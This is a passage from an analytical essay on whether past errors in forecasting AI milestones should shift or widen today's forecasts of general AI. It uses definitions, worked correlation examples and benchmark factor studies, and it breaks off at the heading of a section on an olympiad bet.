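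Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that this weakens what AGI has historically meant. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They argue that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long projects and become unreliable when conditions change. Those failings are real and affect whether AI can do people's jobs. But Legg and Hutter proposed a scale without a pass mark, so critics can't use it to show that AI falls short of AGI. Legg's own forecast is more useful to them, because he is still giving odds on when minimal AGI will arrive and so evidently doubts that it is already here.

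It is also hard to find a single original meaning of AGI. Musser writes that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions but still lacks essential faculties by others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in a 2023 essay that language models were already general, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, would not call a system AGI if it has to read the whole internet to learn what it knows.

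Critics also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could do it with new photographs too, but nobody concluded that they reasoned as people do. Language models often rated the reliability of news sources as human raters did, but gave confident answers in doubtful cases where people withheld judgment. This overconfidence matters in practice, but a difference in process alone does not matter for HLMI, which is defined only by what machines can accomplish and at what cost.

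The critics also cite an estimate that AI will raise total productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This estimate is weak evidence about what AI can do, because it is a forecast and depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology.

Two other replies imply that no ordinary test could establish general AI. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the statistical prediction designers built into language models is enough to explain what they do, and that establishing general intelligence would require behaviour this mechanism could not fully explain. He allows that AGI is possible in principle, but every computer program works by some mechanism that people built, so it is hard to see how one could meet his condition. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system it would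 have to reproduce. If that is right, every dated forecast of AGI is too early, and the errors will grow with time.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to Chen and his colleagues, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". This is the most important of the objections for forecasts. Chen compares machines with an individual person, but HLMI requires machines to do every job, which no individual can. A machine could easily be as general as any one person and still fall far short of HLMI, so settling the dispute between Chen and his critics either way would not resolve the survey forecasts of HLMI.

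### What happens to forecasts of general AI

The choice of definition can change a general forecast's error by decades. The table compares five forecasts with three possible arrival dates: 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared that AGI had arrived; 2026, when Huang did; and 2047, the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, as an example of a stricter definition.

| Forecast | If general AI arrived in 2023 | If in 2026 | If in 2047 |
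|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962: 1978 | 45 years too early | 48 years too early | 69 years too early |
| Minsky, 1967: about 1997 | 26 years too early | 29 years too early | 50 years too early |
| Computer scientists, 1972: 2022 | 1 year too early | 4 years too early | 25 years too early |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13: 2040 | 17 years too late | 14 years too late | 7 years too early |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016: 2061 | 38 years too late | 35 years too late | 14 years too late |

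A stricter standard makes the old forecasts look more premature and the recent ones less late. Under the loosest standard, the 1972 poll is almost exactly right, while the 2016 survey has one of the largest too-late errors on record. As the standard gets stricter, the forecast from Müller and Bostrom's respondents changes from too late to too early.

A fair score uses the definition the forecaster was given, even if the word's meaning has since changed. The 2016 survey asked about HLMI, which includes physical work, and neither the language models of 2023 nor Astra meets that definition. The 35-year error in the table is therefore not a real error, at least so far.

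This rule is harder to apply to the older forecasts because their wording was loose. Someone could reasonably argue that machines in 2026 lack only Minsky's "few compartments of intellect", which would make his error 29 years. If long projects or sound judgment in doubtful cases count as more than a few compartments, his error is still growing. Either way he was decades too early, so the direction of the old errors is much more certain than their size.

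### Criteria fixed in advance

Writing the criteria down beforehand prevents much of this redefining. Gary Marcus, one of the critics of the *Nature* argument, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten very different tasks and specified that doing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. When Huang announced AGI, Marcus could refer to that list instead of thinking of a new objection. The list will also make it hard for him to dismiss a system that does eight of the ten. Metaculus's question about "weakly general AI" also lists its tests beforehand.

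But even with fixed criteria, people can disagree about exactly what was tested. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Whether a forecast that AI would reach 90% was right therefore depends on which set-up the question's author had in mind. Similarly, an unreleased OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes solution and Astra helped to check it, so Astra could not get credit for both under a criterion that requires one system to do everything.

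Published criteria also give developers a target. François Chollet, who devised the original ARC test, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can give a system skill without any general ability to reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* compares this with the long dispute among psychologists over what intelligence tests measure. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to avoid the problem by using environments the AI has not seen, but cautions that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

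A precise criterion can still be a bad proxy for general intelligence. Few criteria are clearer than beating the world chess champion, and Deep Blue met that one in 1997. But people had to look at what else Deep Blue could do to learn whether winning required general intelligence.

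## Whether opposite errors cancel

Even when everyone agrees on the definitions and the scores, the offset argument depends on its third premise, that too-early forecasts of general AI and too-late forecasts of narrow tasks are errors of the same kind. Armstrong and colleagues propose sorting AI predictions into types before judging them. The famous predictions they analyse include the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, and the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. A research plan and a philosophical argument can't go wrong in the same way. Forecasts that give dates look more alike, but they still differ in subject, in time span, in how their errors are measured, and in who made them and how.

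### How the two records differ

Forecasts of general AI often have different targets even when they use the same words. AI Impacts quotes two researchers who answered the same interview question about AI "roughly as good as humans". Pei Wang took this to mean AI that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, regardless of what it can do. Nils Nilsson took it to mean AI that could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. If they had given only years, nobody would have known that the years referred to different things. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord includes this confusion in a list of fourteen common mistakes. Forecasts of general AI can be hard to compare with each other, and comparing them with a forecast about school essays is even harder.

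The famous general forecasts also had longer horizons, about twenty to fifty years, compared with less than ten for most of the narrow forecasts that have resolved. A forecaster can extend a trend to predict next year's benchmark score, but has to guess at methods nobody has invented to predict AI thirty years ahead. The same person could easily be too cautious in the short-term forecast and too bold in the long-term one.

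Which record looks worse depends on whether we measure errors in years or as ratios. On Alexander's figures, the 2022 forecasts for the five tasks that ChatGPT soon did were 16 to 40 times too long, but none was off by more than ten years. Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any work within twenty years is only 3.3 times too short so far, but it is already off by 46 years.

Ratios are the natural measure of error if forecasters misjudge how fast a field moves, because at half the expected pace every milestone takes twice as long. Years are more natural if a single event, such as a funding cut, delays every milestone by the same amount. The choice matters a lot for today's forecasts. AI Impacts guesses that groups selected for optimism give dates about two decades too early. Adding twenty years to a forecast of forty years makes the wait 1.5 times as long, but adding them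 to a forecast of five years makes it five times as long.

The people making the forecasts also changed. Most of the famous early forecasts were public statements by a few enthusiasts, while the recent ones come largely from surveys and organised panels. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that the computer scientists polled in 1972, who were more cautious than the famous enthusiasts, were not substantially more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys. Some of the apparent difference between the eras therefore comes from comparing enthusiasts with ordinary researchers.

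Finally, forecasters used different methods. Simon reasoned from a few working programs. In *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) suspects that survey respondents mostly answer off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. By contrast, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that forecasters in the 2022 tournament deliberated in several stages over four months.

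In a companion study on when advanced AI might arrive, Muehlhauser (2016) cites a large review of old technology forecasts, which suggests that extrapolating measured trends usually works better than expert judgment. Benchmarks provide such trends for specific tasks, but general AI has no agreed measure to extrapolate. Forecasters usually extrapolate computing power instead, as Moravec and Waltz did, but Muehlhauser gives that approach very little weight. Extrapolating a direct measure of progress, the method behind the best recent task forecasts, is therefore mostly unavailable for general AI.

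### Averaging the errors

If we average the two records to get a rough correction despite all these differences, the result depends almost entirely on how we average them.

In an invented example, forecasters predicted once that general AI would take 20 years. It still hasn't arrived after 60 years, so the actual time is at least 3 times the forecast. They also predicted that nine specific tasks would take eight years each, and each took three years, or 0.375 of the forecast time.

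Let rᵢ be the actual time divided by the forecast time for item i, and wᵢ the weight we give that item, with the weights adding up to 1. The correction factor is then

c = exp(Σ wᵢ ln rᵢ)

This is a geometric mean, in which a forecast three times too short cancels one three times too long. If the two records get equal weight, the factor is √(3 × 0.375), or about 1.06. If each of the ten items gets equal weight, it is (3 × 0.375⁹)^(1/10), or about 0.46. A new forecast of 20 years becomes 21 years in the first case and 9 in the second.

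Other ways of averaging the same ten errors give other answers.

| What we average | Equal weight for each record | Equal weight for each item |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios, by geometric mean | 21 years | 9 years |
| Ratios, by ordinary mean | 34 years | 13 years |
| Errors in years | 38 years | 20 years |

Both weightings are open to sensible objections. Weighting the records equally lets one forecast count for as much as nine, while weighting the items equally lets anyone change the result by splitting one task into two or adding benchmarks that rise together. We could allow for that overlap. If the nine errors are so closely related that they count as only 1.8 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the geometric mean gives a factor of 0.79 and a corrected forecast of 16 years. This is better, but it still assumes that errors about tasks and errors about general AI measure the same thing.

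The result also depends on which forecast represents the general record. The median answer in 1972 was 50 years, and 54 have passed, so that forecast is 1.08 times too short so far. Using it in place of the 20-year forecast, with equal weight for each record, lowers the factor from 1.06 to 0.64, which corrects 20 years to 13. If general AI still hasn't arrived 100 years after the 20-year forecast was made, the factor based on that forecast rises from 1.06 to 1.37, which corrects 20 years to 27.

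The factor of 1.06, which would mean the errors almost cancel, comes from one choice of unit, weights and examples. Someone who wanted a later or earlier date could get it from the same history by choosing differently.

### Comparing forecasts of the same kind

A fairer test compares forecasts about the same kind of task from different eras. Simon expected a computer chess champion too soon, whereas all the errors Alexander found in the 2022 survey were forecasts that were too late. Since both sets of forecasts were about narrow tasks, this is some evidence that the field's bias has changed.

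But Simon helped build the programs whose progress he forecast, and most survey respondents have no such role. His closest counterparts today are the heads of AI companies, whose predicted dates for specific achievements have mostly been a little too early. Builders' forecasts have therefore erred in the same direction in both eras, though by less today.

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts gives estimates over several rounds, for *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973). They asked AI experts when various products would reach the prototype stage and the market. The study was much more cautious in tone than Simon, describing machines as still remote from the complexity of human thought. Its product dates would be a much fairer comparison with the 2016 and 2022 surveys than four predictions from one talk.

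Recent narrow forecasts don't all err in one direction either. The errors in the 2016 survey were split about evenly between the two directions, and few of its respondents also answered in 2022, so the change between the two surveys may partly reflect who answered. A single correction also wouldn't have suited all the 2025 benchmark forecasts in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Raising every forecast would have improved the one for the hacking test, but worsened the one for software repairs and the two that were almost exactly right.

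Older and recent forecasts of general AI are harder to compare because most of the recent ones have not yet reached their predicted dates. The 1972 poll and the 2016 survey gave similar waits, 50 and 45 years. In 2016, Muehlhauser noticed from a chart of forecasts that the median date had been getting later by about a year every year. He suggests that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say ten to fifty years, because a shorter wait seems reckless and a longer one seems overconfident. If the median date had kept moving later at that rate, it would have been a good reason to distrust any date for general AI.

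Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Ord, describes how the average forecast on Metaculus fell over five years from about fifty years away to about five. Since 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has moved his dates later, while Erdil has moved his earlier. These revisions show that opinion has changed, but not which forecasts were wrong.

In 2016 Muehlhauser confidently and correctly predicted that HLMI, which he defined as AI able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, would not arrive within ten years. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the period he forecast ends in about a year.

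### The case for keeping a discount

People who still want to move today's forecasts of general AI to later dates can reply that only the record of past forecasts of general AI concerns the right target, and that this record stays the same however many narrow tasks AI masters earlier than forecast.

This argument is strongest when it concerns particular people. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* points out that some well-known people who now expect AGI soon have made aggressive predictions before and been wrong. Comparing a person's forecasts with their own earlier ones keeps the forecaster the same, and often the target too, so it avoids most of the problems with comparing eras. Those earlier errors are a good reason to discount these people's dates, but a much weaker reason to discount the median of a survey, because most respondents never made such predictions.

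Sceptics also object that the recent record leaves out the failures. Several companies, including Tesla and Rethink Robotics, tried to automate factory work and fell well short of their plans, and the driverless-car company Cruise shut down its taxi business. On this view, a list of mostly games and exams makes recent forecasters look more cautious than they were.

They are right that practical tasks belong in the record, and including them can change the result. If three robotics tasks each took twice as long as forecast, adding them to the nine early tasks in the example would raise the factor from 1.06 to 1.31 when the records have equal weight, and the 20-year forecast would become 26 years. But a company may fail because it ran out of money or lost to a competitor, so its failure doesn't by itself show that a forecast was wrong. A case counts only if somebody gave a date or a probability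 for what the machines would do. Many people did so for driverless cars, so those are a better example than most factory projects.

### The case for dropping it

Muehlhauser and Karnofsky both doubted that old hype should change current forecasts much. They wrote in 2016, before most of the recent surprises, so their case doesn't depend on opposite errors cancelling.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. If researchers already allow for those failures, a reader who discounts their forecasts for the same failures counts them twice. We usually can't tell whether a forecaster has done this, because few explain their reasoning. In conversation, Muehlhauser sometimes changed people's minds about how much the old failures mattered, but they rarely changed their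 overall timelines.

Karnofsky accepted that there had been at least one period of overconfidence but saw little sign of it after the 1970s. He still favoured discounting experts' forecasts somewhat, because people tend to be enthusiastic about their own field. He thought the history gave little further reason to do so.

The surveyed researchers' forecasts for specific tasks were roughly balanced between too early and too late in 2016, and were too late in 2022. If enthusiasm made researchers expect everything too soon, these forecasts should have been too early. The results count against a general bias towards optimism among these researchers, although they could still be too optimistic about general AI in particular.

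The example of the early critics suggests that examining a forecast's reasons works better than applying a standard correction. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the AI methods of the day, which Muehlhauser judges largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the enthusiasts after fewer than fifteen hours of study in the 1960s, but would probably have become a sceptic after more than forty. He admits that he is judging with hindsight. Still, a reader persuaded by Dreyfus would have doubted the forecasts because the methods looked inadequate, and could have reconsidered when the methods changed, whereas a fixed discount isn't tied to the evidence in this way.

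### Shifting a forecast or widening it

Shifting a forecast moves its median date, while widening it keeps the median and spreads the probability over more years. Opposite errors may cancel when we estimate how far to shift a forecast, but not when we estimate how wide it should be.

In the example, the natural logarithms of the two ratios are 1.10 and −0.98. Their average is only 0.06, so the shift is small when the records have equal weight. Their root mean square is 1.04, which corresponds to a typical error of a factor of about 2.8 in either direction. A forecaster with that history has little reason to change the median but good reason to express more uncertainty.

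Suppose the original forecast of 20 years follows a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm. Widening it raises the standard deviation to 1.

| Forecast | Median | Chance within 5 years | Chance of more than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 years | 0.3% | 3% |
| Shifted earlier | 9 years | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| Widened | 20 years | 8% | 18% |

Shifting the forecast earlier almost rules out a long wait. Widening the forecast extends its 80% range from 11–38 years to 6–72 years, so both a very early and a very late arrival become more likely.

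The amount of widening in this example comes from pooling the records, so it is no more reliable than the shift. The case for some widening is stronger, because each record supports it separately. Good's 1959 range for a useful artificial brain ran out in 1989. AI could do eight of the tasks in the 2022 survey by dates to which respondents had given less than a 10% chance. Both forecasts were too confident, whether or not their errors are of the same kind. The ranges in the 2016 survey held up much better, so not every forecast needs widening.

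Widening a forecast's range also makes it less useful. In 1978 a reporter quoted John McCarthy as saying that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away". A forecast that wide is hard to get wrong, but it is little help to anyone deciding whether to build a robot factory.

Many forecasts of general AI already give wide ranges. In 2016 Muehlhauser gave a 70% range of roughly 10 to 120 years. Forethought reports that Ord's 80% range for AI with transformative effects runs from 3 years to 100, with a median of 2038. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but his 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. When uncertainty is missing from forecasts like these, it is mostly because people quote only the median. Ord remarks that most people treat a named year as the time they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened,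 although a forecaster who gives a median year thinks there is about a 50% chance that it won't have happened by then.

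## When an early milestone bears on the date of general AI

According to the transfer argument, today's forecasts of general AI should be moved to earlier dates. Its first premise, that AI reached many narrow milestones sooner than expected, is right about mathematics and much of writing and coding, but weaker for games and robotics. Its second premise, that whatever brought those milestones early is also bringing general AI, is the disputed one. It can be partly true, and the size of any correction depends on how much the milestones and general AI have in common.

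### How far a surprise carries over

Suppose a forecaster gives one date for a milestone and another for general AI. Suppose also that the logarithm of each waiting time follows a bell curve, as in the earlier example of the 100 tasks, and that the two logarithms have a correlation of r. If r is 0, the milestone's arrival date gives no information about the date of general AI, and if r is 1, it determines that date.

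If the median forecast for the milestone was m years and it actually took t years, the median for general AI should move from M to M′:

ln M′ = ln M + r × (σ_G / σ_N) × (ln t − ln m)

Here σ_N and σ_G are the standard deviations of the logarithms for the narrow milestone and for general AI. The last bracket is the surprise, which is negative when the milestone comes early.

Suppose the median forecast is 8 years for a milestone and 40 years for general AI, with spreads of 0.8 and 1.0 on the log scale. If the milestone arrives in 3 years, the surprise is ln(3/8), or −0.98. The ratio of the spreads is 1.25, so with a correlation of r = 0.6 the logarithm of the general AI median changes by 0.6 × 1.25 × −0.98, or −0.74, and the median falls from 40 years to about 19. With r = 0.1 it falls only to about 35.

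| Correlation r | New median for general AI | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 years | 11–144 years |
| 0.1 | 35 years | 10–127 years |
| 0.3 | 28 years | 8–94 years |
| 0.6 | 19 years | 7–53 years |
| 0.9 | 13 years | 8–23 years |

All these waits start on the day of the original forecast, so three of the years have already passed when the forecaster makes the correction.

Adding more milestones of the same kind doesn't make up for a low correlation with general AI. Suppose nine milestones all come as early as this one, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, so they count as 1.8 independent milestones. If each milestone's error has a correlation of only 0.1 with the error for general AI, all nine lower the median to 32 years, compared with 35 for one.

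How far the general median falls also depends on the spread of the milestone forecast. A forecaster who was very unsure about the milestone, with a spread of 1.6 instead of 0.8, should be only half as surprised by the same early arrival. With r = 0.6, the general median would then fall to 28 years instead of 19.

Surprise here means a departure from what the forecaster expected, not from the past pace. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. But he had seen reasonably good arguments for much faster progress that year, perhaps enough to reach a time horizon of eight hours by August, and that hadn't happened. A forecaster who had expected such progress would have had reason to move their date for general AI later, even though AI was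 advancing faster than before.

Suppose a common cause, such as the pace of progress in language models, explains a fraction s_N of the variance in the milestone's timing and s_G of the variance in general AI's timing, and nothing else links them. The correlation between the two is then r = √(s_N × s_G). If both shares are 60%, r is 0.6. If the common cause explains 60% of the variance for the milestone but only 5% for general AI, r is about 0.17. A low share for either one is enough to prevent most of a surprise about the milestone's date from carrying over to the forecast for general AI.

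### First steps and tasks that were easier than they looked

It is a mistake to read too much into a milestone by assuming that AI research has been moving along a single path to real intelligence, so that any improvement in a program brings it closer. Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, called this the first-step fallacy. As *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* recounts, his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

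Dreyfus's point is that an early success doesn't prove that a method will lead to general AI. Chess supports him, because the methods that beat Kasparov came nowhere near it. But some early successes do lead to much larger ones. The Wright brothers' first flight covered 120 feet, and within sixteen years a plane had crossed the Atlantic nonstop. A milestone may therefore still be progress toward general AI, and finding out requires looking at how the machine did the task.

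Often a task turns out to need less than people thought. In *The AI Progress Paradox*, written around 2023, the software engineer Steve Newman gives the example of the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. He thinks that five years earlier, almost anyone would have said a top score required substantial reasoning. GPT-4 seemed to manage it with shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge. When a milestone arrives early for this reason, the mistake was mostly about what the task required, and s_N is small.

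The olympiad gold medal partly fits this description. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Google's and OpenAI's systems each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. On a less favorable set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold.

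That is a good reason for someone following AI mathematics closely in July 2025 to have learned little from the medal. It doesn't excuse the forecasters of 2022, who had not expected AI to solve problems of that difficulty at all. Their surprise was spread over the three years before the contest, and the medal only made it easy to score.

The explanation that a task was easier than it looked also becomes less convincing each time someone uses it. Olympiad problems have known answers, so a sceptic could reasonably expect a wide gap between solving them and finding new mathematics. Todd did, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. AI went from olympiad gold to the Navier–Stokes solution in a little over a year. If AI passes one exam, then harder tests, and then solves research problems, the more likely explanation is that it has improved at mathematics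 as a whole.

### Tasks that developers aimed at

A milestone can also come early because companies put more money and effort into that task than forecasters expected. Its early arrival is then a reason to expect general AI sooner only if the same effort also helps with other tasks.

Whether an early milestone bears on the date of general AI depends on why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI calls a world where one underlying ability drives the scores "deep" and a world where developers invest in each ability separately "contingent". Benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

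The history of AI includes examples of each. AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models overtook specialised programs on many language tasks after training on little more than uncurated web text. Epoch AI also found a modest sign of the contingent world in models' scores. The main pattern is that all scores rise together. The next largest pattern distinguishes models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and mathematics, and the models that fit it best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

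This pattern was only borderline significant, so it is weak evidence. But even if the date of every milestone depended on what developers chose to work on, general AI could still arrive early. If developers can train models on a new task whenever they choose, and can afford to keep doing so, they could work through the remaining tasks one by one. The early milestones would then be evidence that the method works and that money is available for it. They would be weaker evidence about tasks for which training data is scarce or success is hard to check, and progress would continue only as long as the investment did.

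### The case for a common ability

The main reply to these doubts is that AI's scores on different benchmarks rise together, which suggests that one general ability underlies them. If so, an early milestone suggests that this ability is growing faster than expected, and AI should also master other tasks earlier than forecast.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks on one scale by giving each model a single number for its capability. These numbers predicted benchmark scores well, but the researchers stress that a single number cannot fully describe a model, since one model may be better at coding and another at interpreting images. Two analyses from 2026 reached similar results with more recent models. In one of them, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, one factor explained 75% of the variation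 in scores among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) came closer to the question that matters for general AI by including four benchmarks meant to imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer-service tasks. The study used a July 2026 leaderboard on which 96 model versions had scores for all twelve of its benchmarks. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance, and the work benchmarks did not form a separate factor. A simple average of a model's other eleven scores explained about 77% of the variance in its score on a work benchmark.

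That is fairly strong evidence that the abilities to pass exams and to do short office tasks have been growing together. It is somewhat weaker than it looks because the eleven other scores included the remaining work benchmarks. Zhu also found that describing each model by three factors instead of one average raised the figure to 81%, at least with the statistical methods that fitted the data best. One general ability therefore leaves some differences between models unexplained.

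Some of this again comes from comparing models of different ages. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was wide enough that the true fall could have been zero. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a similar adjustment on a smaller set of older models lowered the share from 90% to 77%.

This adjustment shows whether a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its age is also unusually good at coding. The transfer argument concerns a slightly different question, whether other abilities will also improve faster than forecast if mathematics does. A trend that raises every score at once is the kind of common cause the argument relies on. But forecast errors may still be less closely correlated than scores, because forecasters may already have allowed for the trend in one subject and not in the other.

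Some evidence also suggests that the common factor has been getting weaker. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds that this factor explained 92% of the variance on four tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence at most. If the trend is real, a surprise in mathematics should carry over less to other tasks today than in 2023.

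The more serious limit is that all of these analyses use benchmarks made up of tasks a language model can attempt on a computer. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the high correlation partly as a fault, because it means that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Newman's analogy is that winning all four major tennis tournaments is impressive, but nobody expects the player who does it to win the Tour de France next.

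Newman thought that a new employee could do each milestone of his time without any background, and that a qualified person could do each in a few minutes without revising. The second claim no longer holds, since METR's time horizon now runs to many hours, which is some evidence for a common ability. It is still unknown how well benchmark scores predict progress on tasks without benchmarks.

### Waiting for the slowest part

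Even a strong common ability may not help much if general AI requires machines to do every task. HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last task, so achieving one of the others earlier does not by itself bring HLMI forward.

Suppose that general AI needs ten abilities that develop independently, each with a median wait of 20 years and a spread of 1.0. The median wait for all ten is about 90 years, because at least one of them will very likely be slow. If AI masters one of the ten tomorrow, the median falls to 85 years. If it masters five, the median falls to 62 years, about two thirds of the original wait. The median falls to 20 years only when one ability is left.

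The example also shows how one person could make both errors in the historical record. Someone who dates general AI by picturing a typical ability instead of the slowest one would predict twenty years, which is far too early. The same person could easily predict dates that are too late for several individual abilities.

Independence is an extreme assumption. With a strong common cause, the ten dates would lie closer together, and an early arrival would bring all of them forward. But there is an old reason to expect some abilities to lag. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that things adults find hard, such as intelligence tests, are comparatively easy for computers, while a one-year-old's skills of seeing and moving are very hard for them. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions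 of years, so people see and move without noticing the difficulty, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work.

The 2016 survey fits the paradox well. Researchers expected machines to fold laundry about 45 years before they could prove theorems fit for top journals, but the predicted date for laundry passed without success, and machines proved such theorems decades earlier than predicted.

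How much an early milestone matters depends on how general AI is defined. HLMI includes physical work, so robotics could determine its date, in which case s_G would be low for any milestone in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so Moravec's paradox has little bearing on it. An olympiad medal could therefore justify a large correction to an AGI forecast but only a small one to an HLMI forecast.

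AI may also be slow to master some kinds of computer work. GPT-6 Astra, which came close to a perfect score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, according to OpenAI figures listed by AGI Society. The lower scores might reflect abilities that will delay general AI, or these two tests might be newer and harder.

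### A date that waits for an Atari game

A forecast on Metaculus shows what can happen when a date depends on the slowest part. The question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) resolves when a single system can pass four tests:

- hold a text conversation well enough to pass a form of the Turing test;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense;
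- beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 of its rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

AI has reportedly met the first three requirements, each in some form, and the game is the main obstacle. Players must make long sequences of moves before they score any points, so a program that learns from its score gets very little feedback. Programs have mastered the game, but with far more than 100 hours of play. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about testing an AI agent on games, describes the question as seemingly "resolved in spirit" since 2020 but still open because of this requirement.

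When the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the median forecast on Metaculus was 18 October 2025. That date passed without a resolution, and the median has since moved later.

| Date of forecast | Median date | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 24 months |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 22 months |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
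| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 14 months |

In the ten months to October 2025, AI won olympiad gold and improved on a wide range of benchmarks, yet the median forecast date for general AI shifted later by ten months. The forecasting question, which success in mathematics alone could not resolve, was still open in July 2026, and Metaculus forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would remain open until November 2029.

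This is the clearest example of the slowest-part argument, but it also shows a weakness in it, because a task that nobody is working on can hold up a forecast without being much evidence of what AI can learn. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of that test's game-like levels. Such an AI may be close to learning an old Atari game quickly. The Atari test may remain unpassed partly because few developers have any reason to attempt it under the stated conditions. One trader on the market bet against a resolution because the rules require a single system to do everything.

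HLMI partly avoids this problem because it depends only on feasibility, but someone then has to judge what a well-funded lab could have achieved if it had tried.

### Starting from a benchmark and adding the gaps

Some forecasters account for the slow parts by estimating when AI will reach the top of a benchmark, listing what a model with a top score still couldn't do, and adding time for each item. Lifland and others used this method in one of the forecasts behind *AI 2027* to estimate when AI would be able to do all the coding of the best engineers at an AI company. They estimated when AI would master the research problems in RE-Bench, then added time for longer projects, bigger and more complicated codebases, work without quick feedback, and several other gaps.

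With this method, the effect of an early milestone depends on whether the gaps will also take less time than expected. Suppose the forecaster in the first example expected AI to pass a benchmark in 8 years and allowed 32 more for the gaps, for a total of 40. AI passes it in 3. If the gaps will still take 32 years, the new total is 35. If whatever sped up progress on the benchmark also halves the time for the gaps, the total is 19. The correlation model gave almost exactly these results for r = 0.1 and r = 0.6, so people who disagree about r largely disagree about whether the gaps will take less time too.

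The evidence on gaps is mixed. In mathematics, the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new results closed much faster than Todd expected. In driving, the gap was far wider than it looked. In a 2007 contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, several self-driving cars completed a course with simulated city traffic. Newman points out that sixteen years later, after millions of driverless miles, companies were still discovering new difficulties, such as people putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets and a car driving into wet concrete. Waymo has since expanded its driverless taxi service to several American cities, so the gap has started to close, but only after many years.

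Newman thinks general AI is like self-driving, in that the later difficulties become visible only once the earlier ones are solved. If he is right, the forecaster's list of gaps will tend to be too short, and an early milestone may even lengthen it. A reasonable allowance for unforeseen gaps would help, but there is no good way to measure how large it should be.

The benchmark doesn't provide the missing measure either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small increase in a benchmark score can be a huge increase in capability, or the reverse. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean that AI has covered 90% of the distance to general AI, or even to being good at the subject the benchmark tests.

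### The olympiad bet

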